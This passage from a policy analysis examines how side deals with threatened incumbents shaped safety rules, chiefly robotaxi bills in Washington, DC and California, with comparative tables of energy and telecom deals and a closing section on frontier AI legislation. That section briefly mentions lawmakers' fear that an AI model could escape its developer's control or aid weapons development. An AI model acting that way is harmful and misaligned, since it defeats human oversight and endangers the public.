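| Bargaining rights | None | Ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers | Neutral for safety |
| Driver retraining | Half of the fund, with no end date | A quarter of the fund for three years, then nothing | Neutral for safety |
| Fleet size | 200 cars per company until the city approved more | 200 per company and 800 citywide, unless the council passed a new law | Mainly job-protecting |
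| Remote operators | No limits | City may limit their hours and the cars each handles, and require a driving licence | Hazard-reducing, and adds jobs |
| Stopping a dangerous fleet | Written notice and time to correct the problem | Immediate stop if the threat is imminent | Hazard-reducing |
| City misses its deadline | City explains the delay in writing | Application succeeds automatically | Loosens a safety check |
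| Testing before applying | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles | Mixed |
| Crash reports | Within 8 hours, for any damage or injury | Within 12 hours, for injuries or damage above $1,000 | Slightly looser |
| Charges | $1 million, then $5 million, then 15 cents a mile | $15,000, then $750 per car, then 7.5 cents a mile | Neutral for safety |
| Privately owned automated cars | Registration, insurance, liability and crash reports | A study by 2028 | Looser |
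| Wheelchair access | Booking system for disabled passengers | A fifth of each fleet accessible by 2034 | Neutral for safety |

The revision gave drivers a right to organise but cut most of the money for retraining them. Suppose a company runs 200 cars for three years and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. Under the May terms it would pay $6 million in fees and $4.5 million in mileage charges, and half the total, $5.25 million, would go to retraining. Under the November terms it would pay about $165,000 in fees and $2.25 million in mileage charges, and a quarter of the total, about $600,000, would go to retraining. Four such companies would fill the citywide cap and provide about $70 in retraining money for each of the 35,000 gig workers, compared with $600 under the May terms. Both sums are overestimates, because the city would deduct its own costs first. A drivers' union could still prefer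 the November terms, because retraining, like severance pay, would shrink its membership.

The fixed cap is the clearest case of job protection. The May text let a company expand after the department approved its plan, which covered parking, empty trips and fair service across the city but nothing specific about crashes. The revision removed that option, so a company that had driven 10 million miles without hurting anyone would still have needed a new law to add its 201st car. Drivers would have kept most of their work. If each of the 800 robotaxis had done the work of four people, they would have replaced 3,200 of the 35,000 gig workers, or about 9 per cent.

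The most valuable safety change had little to do with drivers' jobs. Under the May bill, the department would have had to notify the company in writing, wait for its reply and, if it still saw an unreasonable risk, allow more time for repairs before it could restrict or suspend the permit. The company could appeal, and the penalty would lapse if the appeals office failed to hold a hearing within 90 days. A fleet that had started running red lights could have stayed on the road for most of that process. The revision let the department stop such a fleet the same day.

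Most of the changes that loosened safety rules helped the companies. Automatic approval would have partly protected them against another stalled permit, but an overworked department could have let in an unsafe operator by missing a deadline. The shorter test is harder to judge. Driverless miles are better evidence than miles with an operator aboard, because an operator can prevent crashes that a test should reveal. Either distance, like Michigan's million miles, is too short to provide much evidence about serious crashes. The later deadline for crash reports would matter mainly if a software fault affected a whole fleet and the city needed to know within hours.

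Carmakers gained most from the change on private cars. The May bill would have made them liable for crashes while an automated system was driving, and let victims claim from them directly. The rule would have affected few cars at first, because the bill allowed private owners to use only systems that need a driver's constant attention. It would have mattered more as carmakers began to sell cars that drive themselves.

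The revision tightened some rules and loosened others, and drivers had no obvious reason to want the looser ones. Companies may have accepted the fixed cap and the organising rights in return for lower charges, a guaranteed deadline and lighter reporting. The model predicts that pattern when an entrant is near the limit of what it will accept. The texts are consistent with such a trade, but Allen may have made each change for a separate reason.

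### The offer fails

Bash reported that the committee killed the bill on 12 November, two days after Allen unveiled the revision. Allen chairs that committee, so the bargain failed among the colleagues he had the best chance of persuading. Two days gave a union very little time to consult its members about a right that no other American city had tied to robotaxis.

The drivers had weak reasons to accept. As long as no bill passed, driverless taxis stayed illegal in the District, which protected fares better than a cap of 800 cars would. The council could also grant bargaining rights in a separate bill without lifting the ban. A later council could raise the cap once the companies had thousands of local customers to lobby for them.

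The companies also had little to gain from the bill. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs keep a third or more of a robotaxi fleet off the road at any time, so a company with 200 cars would have about 130 in service. Even if the council had passed the bill, paid rides would have been unlikely before 2028. The bill would still have needed funding in the city's budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress, and the transport department would then have had 225 days to open applications.

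New York's robotaxi plan failed from a similar starting point. In early 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan when it became clear the legislature would not support it. State law still required a human driver, so taxi and ride-hailing drivers kept their protection without conceding anything. A legislator who wants robotaxis in such a state has to offer drivers something they value more than a ban, and they may well value retraining money or bargaining rights less.

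### What does a year's delay cost?

The ban in Washington protects the public only if robotaxis would crash more than the drivers they replace. The best evidence on that comes from Waymo, which had driven more than 127 million miles by September 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its own comparison over about that distance, Waymo found that its rate of serious-injury crashes was roughly 90 per cent below that of human drivers in the same cities. Its earlier figure was 85 per cent.

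The main weakness of the comparison is that Waymo's staff built the human benchmark. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so researchers have to estimate them, while robotaxi companies must report even small collisions. The comparison is more reliable for serious injuries, which rarely go unrecorded. Insurance data support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars.

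Federal crash counts are less useful. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that companies told NHTSA of 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals don't include miles driven, so they can't give a crash rate. They also don't assign fault, so a crash counts even if another driver hits the robotaxi at a red light.

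Waymo's record is also weak evidence about its competitors. In August 2023, California halved the fleet of 300 cars that Cruise could run in San Francisco, after one collided with a fire engine. It suspended Cruise's permits that October, after a car hit a pedestrian and stopped on top of the victim. The emergency stop in Allen's revised bill would have suited a case like that.

A rough estimate of what Washington gave up starts with 800 cars driving 50,000 miles each, or 40 million miles a year. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, about one person would die every two years if human drivers covered that distance. If robotaxis prevented nine in ten of those deaths, each year's delay would lead to slightly under half an additional death, along with a larger number of serious injuries. The true toll may be smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a train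 and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. With 8,000 cars and no cap, the toll would be ten times higher. On these figures, the fixed cap would eventually have led to more deaths than the first year or two of the ban.

Crash rates leave out one harm. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may hit nobody and still delay the crew.

### California's staffing rule

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Four months earlier, a robotaxi got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City. A highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability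 Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

Cortese's bill, SB 1246, responded to failures like these. SEIU California, the union that had won bargaining rights for ride-hailing drivers in the 2025 deal with Uber and Lyft, sponsored it. Firefighters and highway patrol officers supported it. The table shows how the bill's text changed between spring and 30 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed it into law. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

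| Requirement | March text | May text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | One for every five | Enough to respond immediately; no ratio |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a limit set by the DMV | Sent immediately; DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Who must be in the United States | All remote staff and technicians, with a California licence | The same | Remote drivers only, with a licence valid in California |
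| Moving a stalled car | Within 5 minutes, or 30 if it needs towing | The same | No general limit |
| Access for emergency crews | Emergency steering wheel in every car | A way to disable the car and put it in neutral | Remote staff may do this if the car has no manual controls |

The staffing ratio would have created the most jobs. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. At one for every three cars, a fleet of that size would need 1,000.

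Evidence for the ratio was mixed. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited a study in which Bogg and Birrell found that one person could effectively watch five to seven automated cars, and up to nine for short periods. People who watched only three tended to micromanage, and mistook normal driving for a fault. On that evidence, the March ratio was worse for safety than a looser one. But the people in the study monitored their cars continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants respond when a car asks for help, so the study doesn't establish the right ratio for Waymo.

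More staff would help when many cars stall together. If 1,500 cars needed help at once and each took three minutes, 70 assistants would need more than an hour to clear the queue, while 500 would need nine minutes. But most of the 500 would have little to do on an ordinary day. Software that could handle a dead traffic light without human help would shorten the queue at far lower cost.

In June the Assembly committee recommended removing the ratio. It argued that robotaxis would improve, so a ratio based on today's cars would soon be out of date. It also wanted to see the effect of an existing rule that will require companies, from July 2026, to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The committee called a fixed arrival time for technicians unreasonable because traffic in California's cities is unpredictable. By the next hearing, on 1 July, the bill no longer included either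 requirement.

The signed law regulates how companies respond when their cars need help. Companies must have enough staff and communications capacity to handle every request for remote help immediately. In a failure that affects much of a fleet, they must tell emergency dispatchers where the cars are and send technicians to those that nobody can move remotely. They must also report response times to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV will publish a summary for each company. Companies can choose whether to fix the software or hire more people, and the public can judge them by the published figures. But the law excuses slow remote help when a wider telecommunications failure has cut the cars' connections. A power cut that also shut down phone masts could fall within that exception, which would weaken the rule in the kind of emergency that led to it.

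### Which parts protected jobs?

SEIU told legislators that because robotaxis replace human drivers in the United States, the new jobs they create should be in the country too. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. The spring version of the bill would have required remote assistants for cars in California to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The Assembly committee pointed out that only California residents can get one, so the rule would also have excluded workers from other states.

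The signed law applies the location rule only to remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance. Waymo says it has none, so it can leave its assistants where they are. The distinction makes sense for safety because a delayed signal can cause a crash when someone is steering remotely, but matters much less when someone is telling a stationary car which way to go around an obstacle.

A job-protecting provision on technicians survived in a softer form. It had required any contractor that supplied them to employ at least 50. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) called this standard seemingly arbitrary, since a small towing firm nearby might clear a road sooner than a large contractor half an hour away. The final text also accepts contractors that use towing firms with an agreement with the highway patrol or a local agency. Such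 an agreement helps show that a towing firm is reliable, whatever its size.

The steering-wheel requirement would have affected Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that builds cars without a steering wheel, more than Waymo, which uses cars with ordinary controls. Zoox registered as an opponent of the bill. Waymo did not register under its own name, although the industry's trade association opposed the bill. The signed law lets a company like Zoox comply if its remote staff can move the car, put it in neutral or shut it down when an emergency crew asks.

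No opponent on the June list had dropped out by the 1 July hearing, even though legislators had removed the ratio and the fixed arrival time. Teamsters California and the school employees' association supported the bill in June, when it still contained a ratio, but neither was on the July list of supporters. They were also missing from the list that Cortese's office published after the bill passed, which included the police chiefs' association. The Teamsters' absence is weak evidence that they lost interest, because groups sometimes fail to renew a letter of support, but it is what one would expect of a union that cared most about jobs.

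The Assembly passed the final text by 65 votes to 11 and the Senate agreed to it by 28 to 7. Legislators kept most of the provisions that emergency services (the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms) had asked for, and dropped most of those sought by the labour movement (the "bootleggers").

The bill's enforcement and timing both weakened before it became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) noted that the March text relied on civil penalties rather than criminal ones, as the law still does. The May text would have let local authorities penalise any drivable car that blocked a road for more than five minutes, but under the signed law a city has to sue, and a court can impose up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician or notify the authorities. The penalty in the headline of Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*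 (2026) is up to $10,000 for a car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after a crew asks for a technician. None of these penalties applies until 1 July 2028.

Even so, SB 1246 makes the existing rules stricter. Robotaxis were already legal in California, and without the law, companies would have had no statutory duty to send technicians or publish their response times. Union sponsorship helped make those duties law. California bills that protected jobs more openly did worse. A 2025 bill to ban driverless deliveries to homes and businesses had stalled in the Senate by the summer of 2026, and a 2024 bill to let cities refuse robotaxi services died in an Assembly committee. One exception is a 2023 law that requires public transit agencies to notify unions and bargain with them over driverless vehicles, but doesn't restrict the technology.

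### When the ride-hailing company is the incumbent

Uber displaced taxis in the 2010s and could now lose its own business to robotaxis. It sold its driverless-car unit in 2020 and has since made agreements to carry passengers in other companies' driverless cars. One agreement, with the software developer Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, aimed to start service in San Francisco in 2026. Waymo sells rides through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, but in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix it has its own app and doesn't need Uber or its drivers.

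Uber argues that a *hybrid network*, which combines robotaxis with human drivers, serves passengers best. Demand for rides is much higher on a Friday night than on a Tuesday morning. A robotaxi fleet large enough for Friday would stand idle for much of the week, while human drivers can stop working when there are too few passengers. A smaller robotaxi fleet could stay busy all week, with human drivers meeting the extra demand at peak times.

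That is a good business case for mixing the two, but it does not justify a law requiring it. If Uber is right, companies will choose hybrid networks anyway because they cost less. A legal requirement would affect only companies that would rather operate without human drivers, as Waymo does in three cities. Waymo would have to recruit drivers or sell its rides through a company that already has them. Uber's costs would hardly change, so the rule would clearly raise a rival's costs.

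Such a rule would also reduce the safety benefit of robotaxis. If a law reserved 85 per cent of rides for human drivers, and robotaxis had a tenth as many serious crashes per ride, the network would have 86.5 serious crashes for every 100 on an all-human network, compared with 10 on a robotaxi-only one.

A cautious regulator might still want robotaxis to start with a small share of rides, in case a company's software turned out worse than its tests suggested. That would justify limits that rise as a company's crash record improves. A fixed quota for human drivers would hold back the safest company as much as the most dangerous one, so it would mainly protect jobs.

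## Do the cases show cause and effect?

In energy, telephones, ride-hailing and driverless vehicles, lawmakers and regulators made or attempted 21 deals with groups that stood to lose. The table compares each new rule with the one it replaced or, for a bill that died, with the bill's earlier draft. "Mixed" means that some provisions became stricter and others looser. The last two rows show rule changes that came with no side benefit.

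| Deal | Incumbent | Side benefit | Legal default | Level | Coverage | Enforcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers, 1977–79 | Eastern coal mines | Rule that kept their coal in demand | 1971 limit | Stricter | Same | Stricter | Same |
| Acid rain, 1990 | Coal-burning utilities | Free and bonus permits | No national cap | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter | Mixed |
| Waxman–Markey, 2009 (died) | Coal, power and oil companies | Free permits, carbon-capture money | No cap | Looser | Looser | Stricter | Looser |
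| Ohio, 2019 | Nuclear and coal plant owners | Charges on bills | Renewable standard | Looser | Looser | Same | Looser |
| Illinois, 2021 | Nuclear plant owner | $694 million | Renewable standard | Stricter | Stricter | Mixed | Stricter |
| Germany, 2020 | Lignite companies | Up to €4.35 billion | No end date | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Bell companies | Entry to long distance | Closed local networks | Stricter | Same | Mixed | Same |
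| Internet 911 calls, 2008 | Local telephone companies | None; newcomers gained legal protection | 2005 FCC rule | Same | Same | Mixed | Same |
| C-band, 2020 | Satellite operators | Up to $9.7 billion | No 5G in the band | Looser | Same | Same | Looser |
| C-band, 2026 | Satellite operators | $6.3 billion | No 5G in the new part | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter | Mixed |
| Copper lines, 2026 | Telephone companies | Relief from upkeep | Duty to keep service | Unclear | Looser | Looser | Looser |
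| Ride-hailing insurance, 2015 | Car insurers | Right to exclude ride-hailing | Patchy state rules | Stricter | Mixed | Stricter | Same |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Taxi owners | 5 cents a ride | Ban on paper | Stricter | Same | Stricter | Stricter |
| New South Wales, 2015–18 | Taxi licence owners | Up to A$250 million | Ban on paper | Mixed | Stricter | Stricter | Same |
| Quebec, 2017–21 | Taxi permit holders | About C$800 million | Lighter rules for Uber | Mixed | Stricter | Same | Same |
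| California insurance, 2025 | Ride-hailing drivers | Bargaining rights | $1 million of cover | Looser | Same | Same | Same |
| California lawyers, 2026 | Injury lawyers | Uber dropped its fee limit | Existing checks | Mixed | Same | Stricter | Same |
| Michigan, 2016 | Carmakers | Reserved market | Ban except for testing | Looser | Looser | Looser | Looser |
| Federal bills, 2017 (died) | Truck drivers | Trucks left out | Differed by state | – | – | – | – |
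| Washington, D.C., 2026 (died) | Ride-hailing drivers | Bargaining rights, retraining | Ban except for testing | Mixed | Looser | Mixed | Looser |
| California robotaxis, 2026 | Drivers' union | Staffing ratio, later removed | Robotaxis legal | Stricter | Same | Stricter | Mixed |
| Texas, 2017 (no deal) | Taxi trade | None | Austin's fingerprint rule | Looser | Stricter | Mixed | Same |
| California trucks, 2026 (no deal) | Truck drivers | None | Ban | Looser | Looser | Mixed | Looser |

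Many of these entries are judgement calls. More of the 21 deals tightened than loosened the level of the rule (nine against five), its coverage (six against five) and its enforcement (ten against two), but more loosened than tightened its timing (six against three). The enforcement column probably overstates how strong enforcement was, because it records the powers that a text gave officials but not the staff and money they had to use them.

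### Checking the predictions

The prediction about the legal default fits the cases best. Seven of the adopted deals replaced a ban or a well-established rule. Five of those (Ohio, the 2020 C-band order, copper lines, California's insurance cut and Michigan) loosened the rule on at least one measure and tightened it on none. The other eleven started from weak rules, or from bans that companies were already ignoring, and none clearly lowered the level of protection.

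The starting point partly explains the direction of change, since a rule can hardly be stricter than the ban it replaces or looser than no rule at all. The two changes without a side benefit also relaxed strict rules, so some of the five might have happened without a deal. Illinois and the 2026 C-band order are the exceptions. In both, a group with real bargaining power wanted a stricter rule for its own reasons.

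The model also predicted that paying an incumbent for its silence would loosen the rule. But in Germany, RWE took the money and gave up its right to sue, and the rule became stricter on all four measures. The model assumed an incumbent that wants strict rules for its rival, as a taxi union does, whereas a coal company is itself the target of the pollution rule and wants a loose one. In the earlier example, the incumbent's lobbying raised the rule from 6 to 8. If it had wanted a looser rule just as strongly, its lobbying would have lowered the rule from 6 to 4, and paying it to stop would have raised the rule back to 6. So the effect of paying a group depends heavily on whether it had been asking for more safety or less.

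Unconditional cash for taxi owners in Massachusetts, New South Wales and Quebec seems to have done little to strengthen or weaken safety rules, as predicted. Benefits written as rules also lasted longer than cash payments. The scrubber requirement survived a 1990 repeal attempt, while Ohio ended its nuclear payments after two years, although a bribery scandal had much to do with that.

The federal bills of 2017 fit the prediction about votes, since leaving out trucks did not win over the safety-minded senators. The scrubber requirement is the only adopted case of a benefit written as an operating rule. It was stricter on paper but did not measurably cut pollution any further.

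The cases provide no real test of two predictions. Massachusetts came closest to giving an incumbent a share of the newcomer's income, but the share was tiny, and the levies in Australia and Quebec paid off fixed sums. Nobody recorded whether incumbents expected to keep their influence, so we cannot tell whether those who expected to lose it held out for better terms.

### Why the pattern may mislead

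Researchers and journalists write about deals that caused a scandal or became a model. Suppose legislators strike 100 deals, and half of them loosen safety rules. If 30 of the loosening deals attract attention and only 10 of the others do, three-quarters of the known cases will show loosening. The bias can also favour successful deals. Economists have studied the acid rain programme closely, in part because it worked.

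Three of the 21 deals produced no law, so they provide no data on crashes or emissions under one. The true share of failures must be higher, because few people record an offer that a union turns down in private. The laws that do pass may also be the ones whose safety provisions no powerful group objected to.

A harder problem is that a weak safety lobby can produce both a deal and a loose rule. In the model's example, buying the incumbent's silence lowers the rule from 8 to 6. Halving the weight that the legislature gives to the public, without any deal, also lowers it to 6, because the public's ideal rule is still 10 but the two industries pull the rule down by 4 instead of 2. Someone who saw only the final law could not tell which of these had happened. Ohio may be an example, since its legislature cared less about climate policy than Illinois's did before anyone paid a nuclear plant.

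Accidents and elections also affect rules during bargaining. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the Senate was considering driverless cars, and a power cut in San Francisco came shortly before California's robotaxi bill. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a blog post, reports that Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor of Washington, DC, wrote in mid-October 2026 that "DC is facing a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalise driverless cars was irresponsible. The revised bill with bargaining rights appeared more than three weeks later. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes activists and council members debating job losses and public safety. The offer of bargaining rights may have failed because drivers found it too small, or because council members did not want to oppose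 the presumptive next mayor.

### Comparing drafts of one bill

Comparing successive drafts of the same bill avoids several of these problems. The legislature, the technology and usually the sponsor stay the same, and the drafts may be only weeks apart. If a safety provision changes just after an incumbent joins the coalition, the deal is a plausible cause. Bills that failed also have drafts, so a researcher can include them.

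Drafts of California's law cutting ride-hailing insurance link at most 4 per cent of the cut in uninsured-motorist cover to the deal with the drivers' union. Anyone who compared only the law before and after would attribute the whole cut to the deal.

Washington's two drafts are harder to interpret because they came six months apart. In between, the council held a ten-hour hearing at which more than 80 people and organisations testified, according to Rogers, and any of them might have prompted a change. Both drafts made the operating company the legal driver, stopped it from forcing customers into arbitration, and presumed that the automated system was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. Victims' main protections on robotaxi fleets therefore survived the bargaining, but the liability rules for private cars did not.

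A sponsor who expects a fight may weaken a bill before anyone sees it, or may open with a demand they plan to trade away, and the drafts would not show this. California's robotaxi bill first called for one remote worker for every three cars, and the text does not show whether the sponsors ever expected to get that. Drafts also don't record what an agency does afterwards. The EPA set the final form of the scrubber compromise in a rule it wrote two years after Congress had finished.

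A better study would take several hundred bills, including ones that failed, and compare the provisions an incumbent cared about with the other provisions in the same bill. If only the provisions it cared about changed when it joined the coalition, the deal would be the likely cause. Legislatures publish the drafts, so the study is feasible, but nobody seems to have done it for safety rules.

### Would voters pay, and would they keep paying?

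Experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes by assigning conditions at random, but they can only test opinions. Arel-Bundock and Pelc ran three online surveys, each of 2,000 American adults. Participants read about paying $80 billion to close coal-fired power plants, or $10 billion to let the tax authority fill in most people's returns, a reform that tax software companies have long opposed. Some read that the money would go to the industry, others that it would go to its workers, and all then rated the plan from 0 to 10.

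Leaving out neutral answers, 61 per cent supported the coal buyout and just over half supported the tax buyout. Paying coal workers instead of coal companies raised the average rating by about 0.7 points, a moderate effect for a change of a few words. Yet lawmakers gave nearly all the cash in the table to companies and licence owners.

The surveys also tested objections to the buyouts. Telling people that a payment would encourage other groups to block reforms lowered support for the coal buyout but had no clear effect on support for the tax buyout. Telling them that the government would be playing too large a role had no clear effect on either. When people ranked the reasons for refusing, the top reason for coal was that industries that harm society do not deserve public money. For tax, it was that industries that block good reforms do not deserve it.

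Participants then imagined that the coal industry had agreed to close its plants in return for payments over five years, that public health had improved, and that a new government stopped paying after two. Of those who took a side, 43 per cent approved of stopping, compared with 50 per cent for the tax buyout. People who most wanted to close the coal plants were also more willing to break the promise, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 3 per cent of the differences between people. The voters who support providing the money may therefore differ from those who support keeping the promise. Voters might also feel more bound by a promise to miners than by this one, which was to the industry.

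These answers concern hypothetical payments and don't show how strict the accompanying rule would be. *Public Preferences for Economic Reforms Are Shaped More by Design Than Cost*, which reports ten surveys with 10,000 people in five countries, comes closer to that question. About 70 per cent strongly opposed an immediate doubling of energy prices. Opposition fell by nearly half if the increase came in stages, targeted heavy users, or came with compensation. If a delay wins over about as many people as money does, a legislature short of cash will be tempted to offer delays instead, which would fit the six deals in the table that loosened timing.

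### Do the people affected believe the promise?

Incumbents have some reason to share the doubts these surveys raise. In 2016 Alberta's government promised to use money from a new carbon tax to support coal workers and their towns, and some plants began cutting staff before the plan took effect. The next government scrapped the tax and left the workers unsure whether they would be paid. Ontario, which closed its last coal plant in 2014, kept its promise.

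Gazmararian and Tingley (2023), in *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, measured Americans' doubts that government investment would last. They asked people to imagine that the federal government had promised a ten-year investment in their area, and whether the government would then cut, keep or expand it. Of about 3,000 people in a national survey, only 29 per cent felt certain that the investment would continue. The other 71 per cent includes people who were merely unsure, so not all of them disbelieved the promise. Local officials and visitors to county fairs in a fossil-fuel region of Pennsylvania were more pessimistic than the public.

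In another survey, about 70 per cent of people expected workers who lost their jobs in an economic transition to get little or no government help, whether the cause was new technology or government policy. Only 11 per cent of both the public and local officials thought Washington had always kept its economic promises to their area. Trust in the federal government predicted belief in its climate promises better than party or views on global warming did.

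Some of this pessimism was accurate. In September 2022, a month after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, about half of the public expected Republicans to try to reverse it, and in 2025 Republicans cut many of its credits short. But the survey questions were about federal investment in a community. A ride-hailing driver considering a right to bargain, or a satellite company whose payment schedule is written into a federal order, might feel safer. The surveys support the idea that distrust makes incumbents refuse money, but they don't show that any particular incumbent refused for that reason.

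Some workers may object to the offer itself. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) notes that people often protest against schemes that pay workers to give up harmful work, even when the schemes would make society better off.

### Does compensation reduce demands for protection?

The closest statistical evidence comes from trade. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helps workers who lose jobs to imports, and companies can also ask the government for antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) found that counties with a history of successful claims for worker assistance made fewer requests for these duties, after allowing for how hard imports had hit them. The result also held within the steel industry, a heavy user of antidumping duties.

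If safety rules work like tariffs, compensation should reduce demand for rules that protect jobs. A reply from the Cato Institute, which opposes the programme, points out that antidumping duties are only one form of protection, so companies might have asked for others. It also cites a finding that 70 per cent of the legislators who voted against freer trade also supported more spending on worker assistance. Kim and Pelc's comparison is still the stronger evidence on what companies and workers ask for. But counties that win assistance may differ from others in ways the data don't measure, such as how well organised their unions are.

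Researchers seem to have barely studied whether compensated industries later weaken enforcement. Leah Stokes's work on utilities that turned against renewable energy laws is close, but she studied laws that utilities had underestimated and did not compare compensated companies with uncompensated ones. A proper test would need counts of inspections and fines for both groups, before and after the payment. The German lignite companies would be poor subjects because their closure dates leave inspectors little to decide.

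### Passing the law or shaping it

Political scientists who study Congress often argue that a side benefit mainly changes whether a bill passes, whereas all of the above assumes that it changes the rule itself. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans 2004) shows how leaders traded local projects for votes on broad national laws. In 1985 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee, called members hours before a vote to tell them about tax breaks he had added for stadiums, hospitals and parking garages in their districts. Members who planned to vote no got nothing. The reform that followed closed loopholes that powerful lobbies had defended.

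In Drazen and Ilzetzki's model in *Kosher Pork* (2011), spending on members' districts can let a necessary law pass in a crisis when it would otherwise fail. A leader who gives up something valuable to pass the law shows doubtful members that the need is real, so the spending works without bribing anyone to accept a law they think harmful.

This account fits some of the deals well. Paying taxi owners five cents a ride had no visible connection to background checks, just as a stadium in Cleveland had none to income tax rates. The account fits less well where the benefit is part of the rule, as with scrubbers, or where the incumbent cares about the rule itself. For example, a coal company that gets free permits still wants a looser cap, whereas a new parking garage gives a member of Congress no reason to want a different tax rate.

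Emission permits show the difference most clearly. During the Waxman–Markey debate, an article in the environmental magazine Grist argued that fights over free permits build support for a cap without harming the environment. That is right when legislators set the total number of permits first, as they did for acid rain. But when Europe's carbon market opened in 2005, governments largely decided the total and the free permits together. Until 2012, both power companies and heavy industry received more free permits than they needed, according to the research institute Bruegel. The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains part of the surplus, since factories that produced less also emitted less.

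From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits at auction, and the cap eventually began to constrain emissions. The early generosity helped start the market and did not stop governments from tightening it later. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Building and sustaining political support for European carbon pricing* describes a study that recommends continuing this tightening by gradually reducing compensation for high-emitting companies, at a pace that depends on how their foreign competitors fare.

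## What does this mean for laws on frontier AI?

European governments issued too many carbon permits in 2005 but could tighten the cap later because they could count the tons each factory emitted. Lawmakers have no comparable measure for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Lawmakers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or escape its developer's control. The groups whose work AI threatens worry mostly about pay, jobs and copyright. A deal with those groups could leave the safety terms alone, or it could use up the votes and time that safety terms need.

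### Who is threatened, and what do they want?

Writers, artists and publishers want payment when AI companies train models on their work, and protection against AI copies of their voices and faces. Unlike taxi drivers, they can already sue. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Plaintiffs in such cases need to know what a model was trained on, and a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

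Unions want help for people who lose their jobs, and want states to stay free to act when Congress does nothing. Licensed professionals such as therapists and lawyers want to keep certain work for licence holders. Software firms have conflicting interests, because they build products on frontier models but could also lose customers to them. Much of the technology industry would like a single national rule instead of separate state rules.

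Few of these demands concern bioweapons or runaway models. But the groups have had more success in state capitals than in Washington, so many of them oppose any federal law that would override state laws. Many safety campaigners oppose such federal laws too.

### An exemption for musicians, 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering federal safety rules in their place. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, offered to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI unduly. Blackburn accepted but soon changed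 her mind, and on 1 July the Senate removed the pause from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Cruz offered a displaced incumbent a benefit in return for preemption. His deal had no safety terms to loosen, but the pause would probably have blocked the frontier AI safety laws that California and New York enacted within six months of the vote.

In March 2026, the White House again called for preempting state AI laws, this time in a framework for Congress. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI. The framework also suggested letting rights holders bargain together over licences, while leaving the courts to decide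 whether companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. This offer is weaker than it looks, because creators will have little to bargain with if the courts side with the companies.

### Workers get their own part of the bill, June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It came within weeks of a frontier safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

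According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire a government-licensed private body to check their compliance and judge whether the plan was good enough. Federal and state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

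A separate part of the draft dealt with workers, but it would not have paid them anything or delayed layoffs. American employers must already give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The draft would have required them to say in the notice whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect, and spent a year studying an aid programme for displaced workers, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance.

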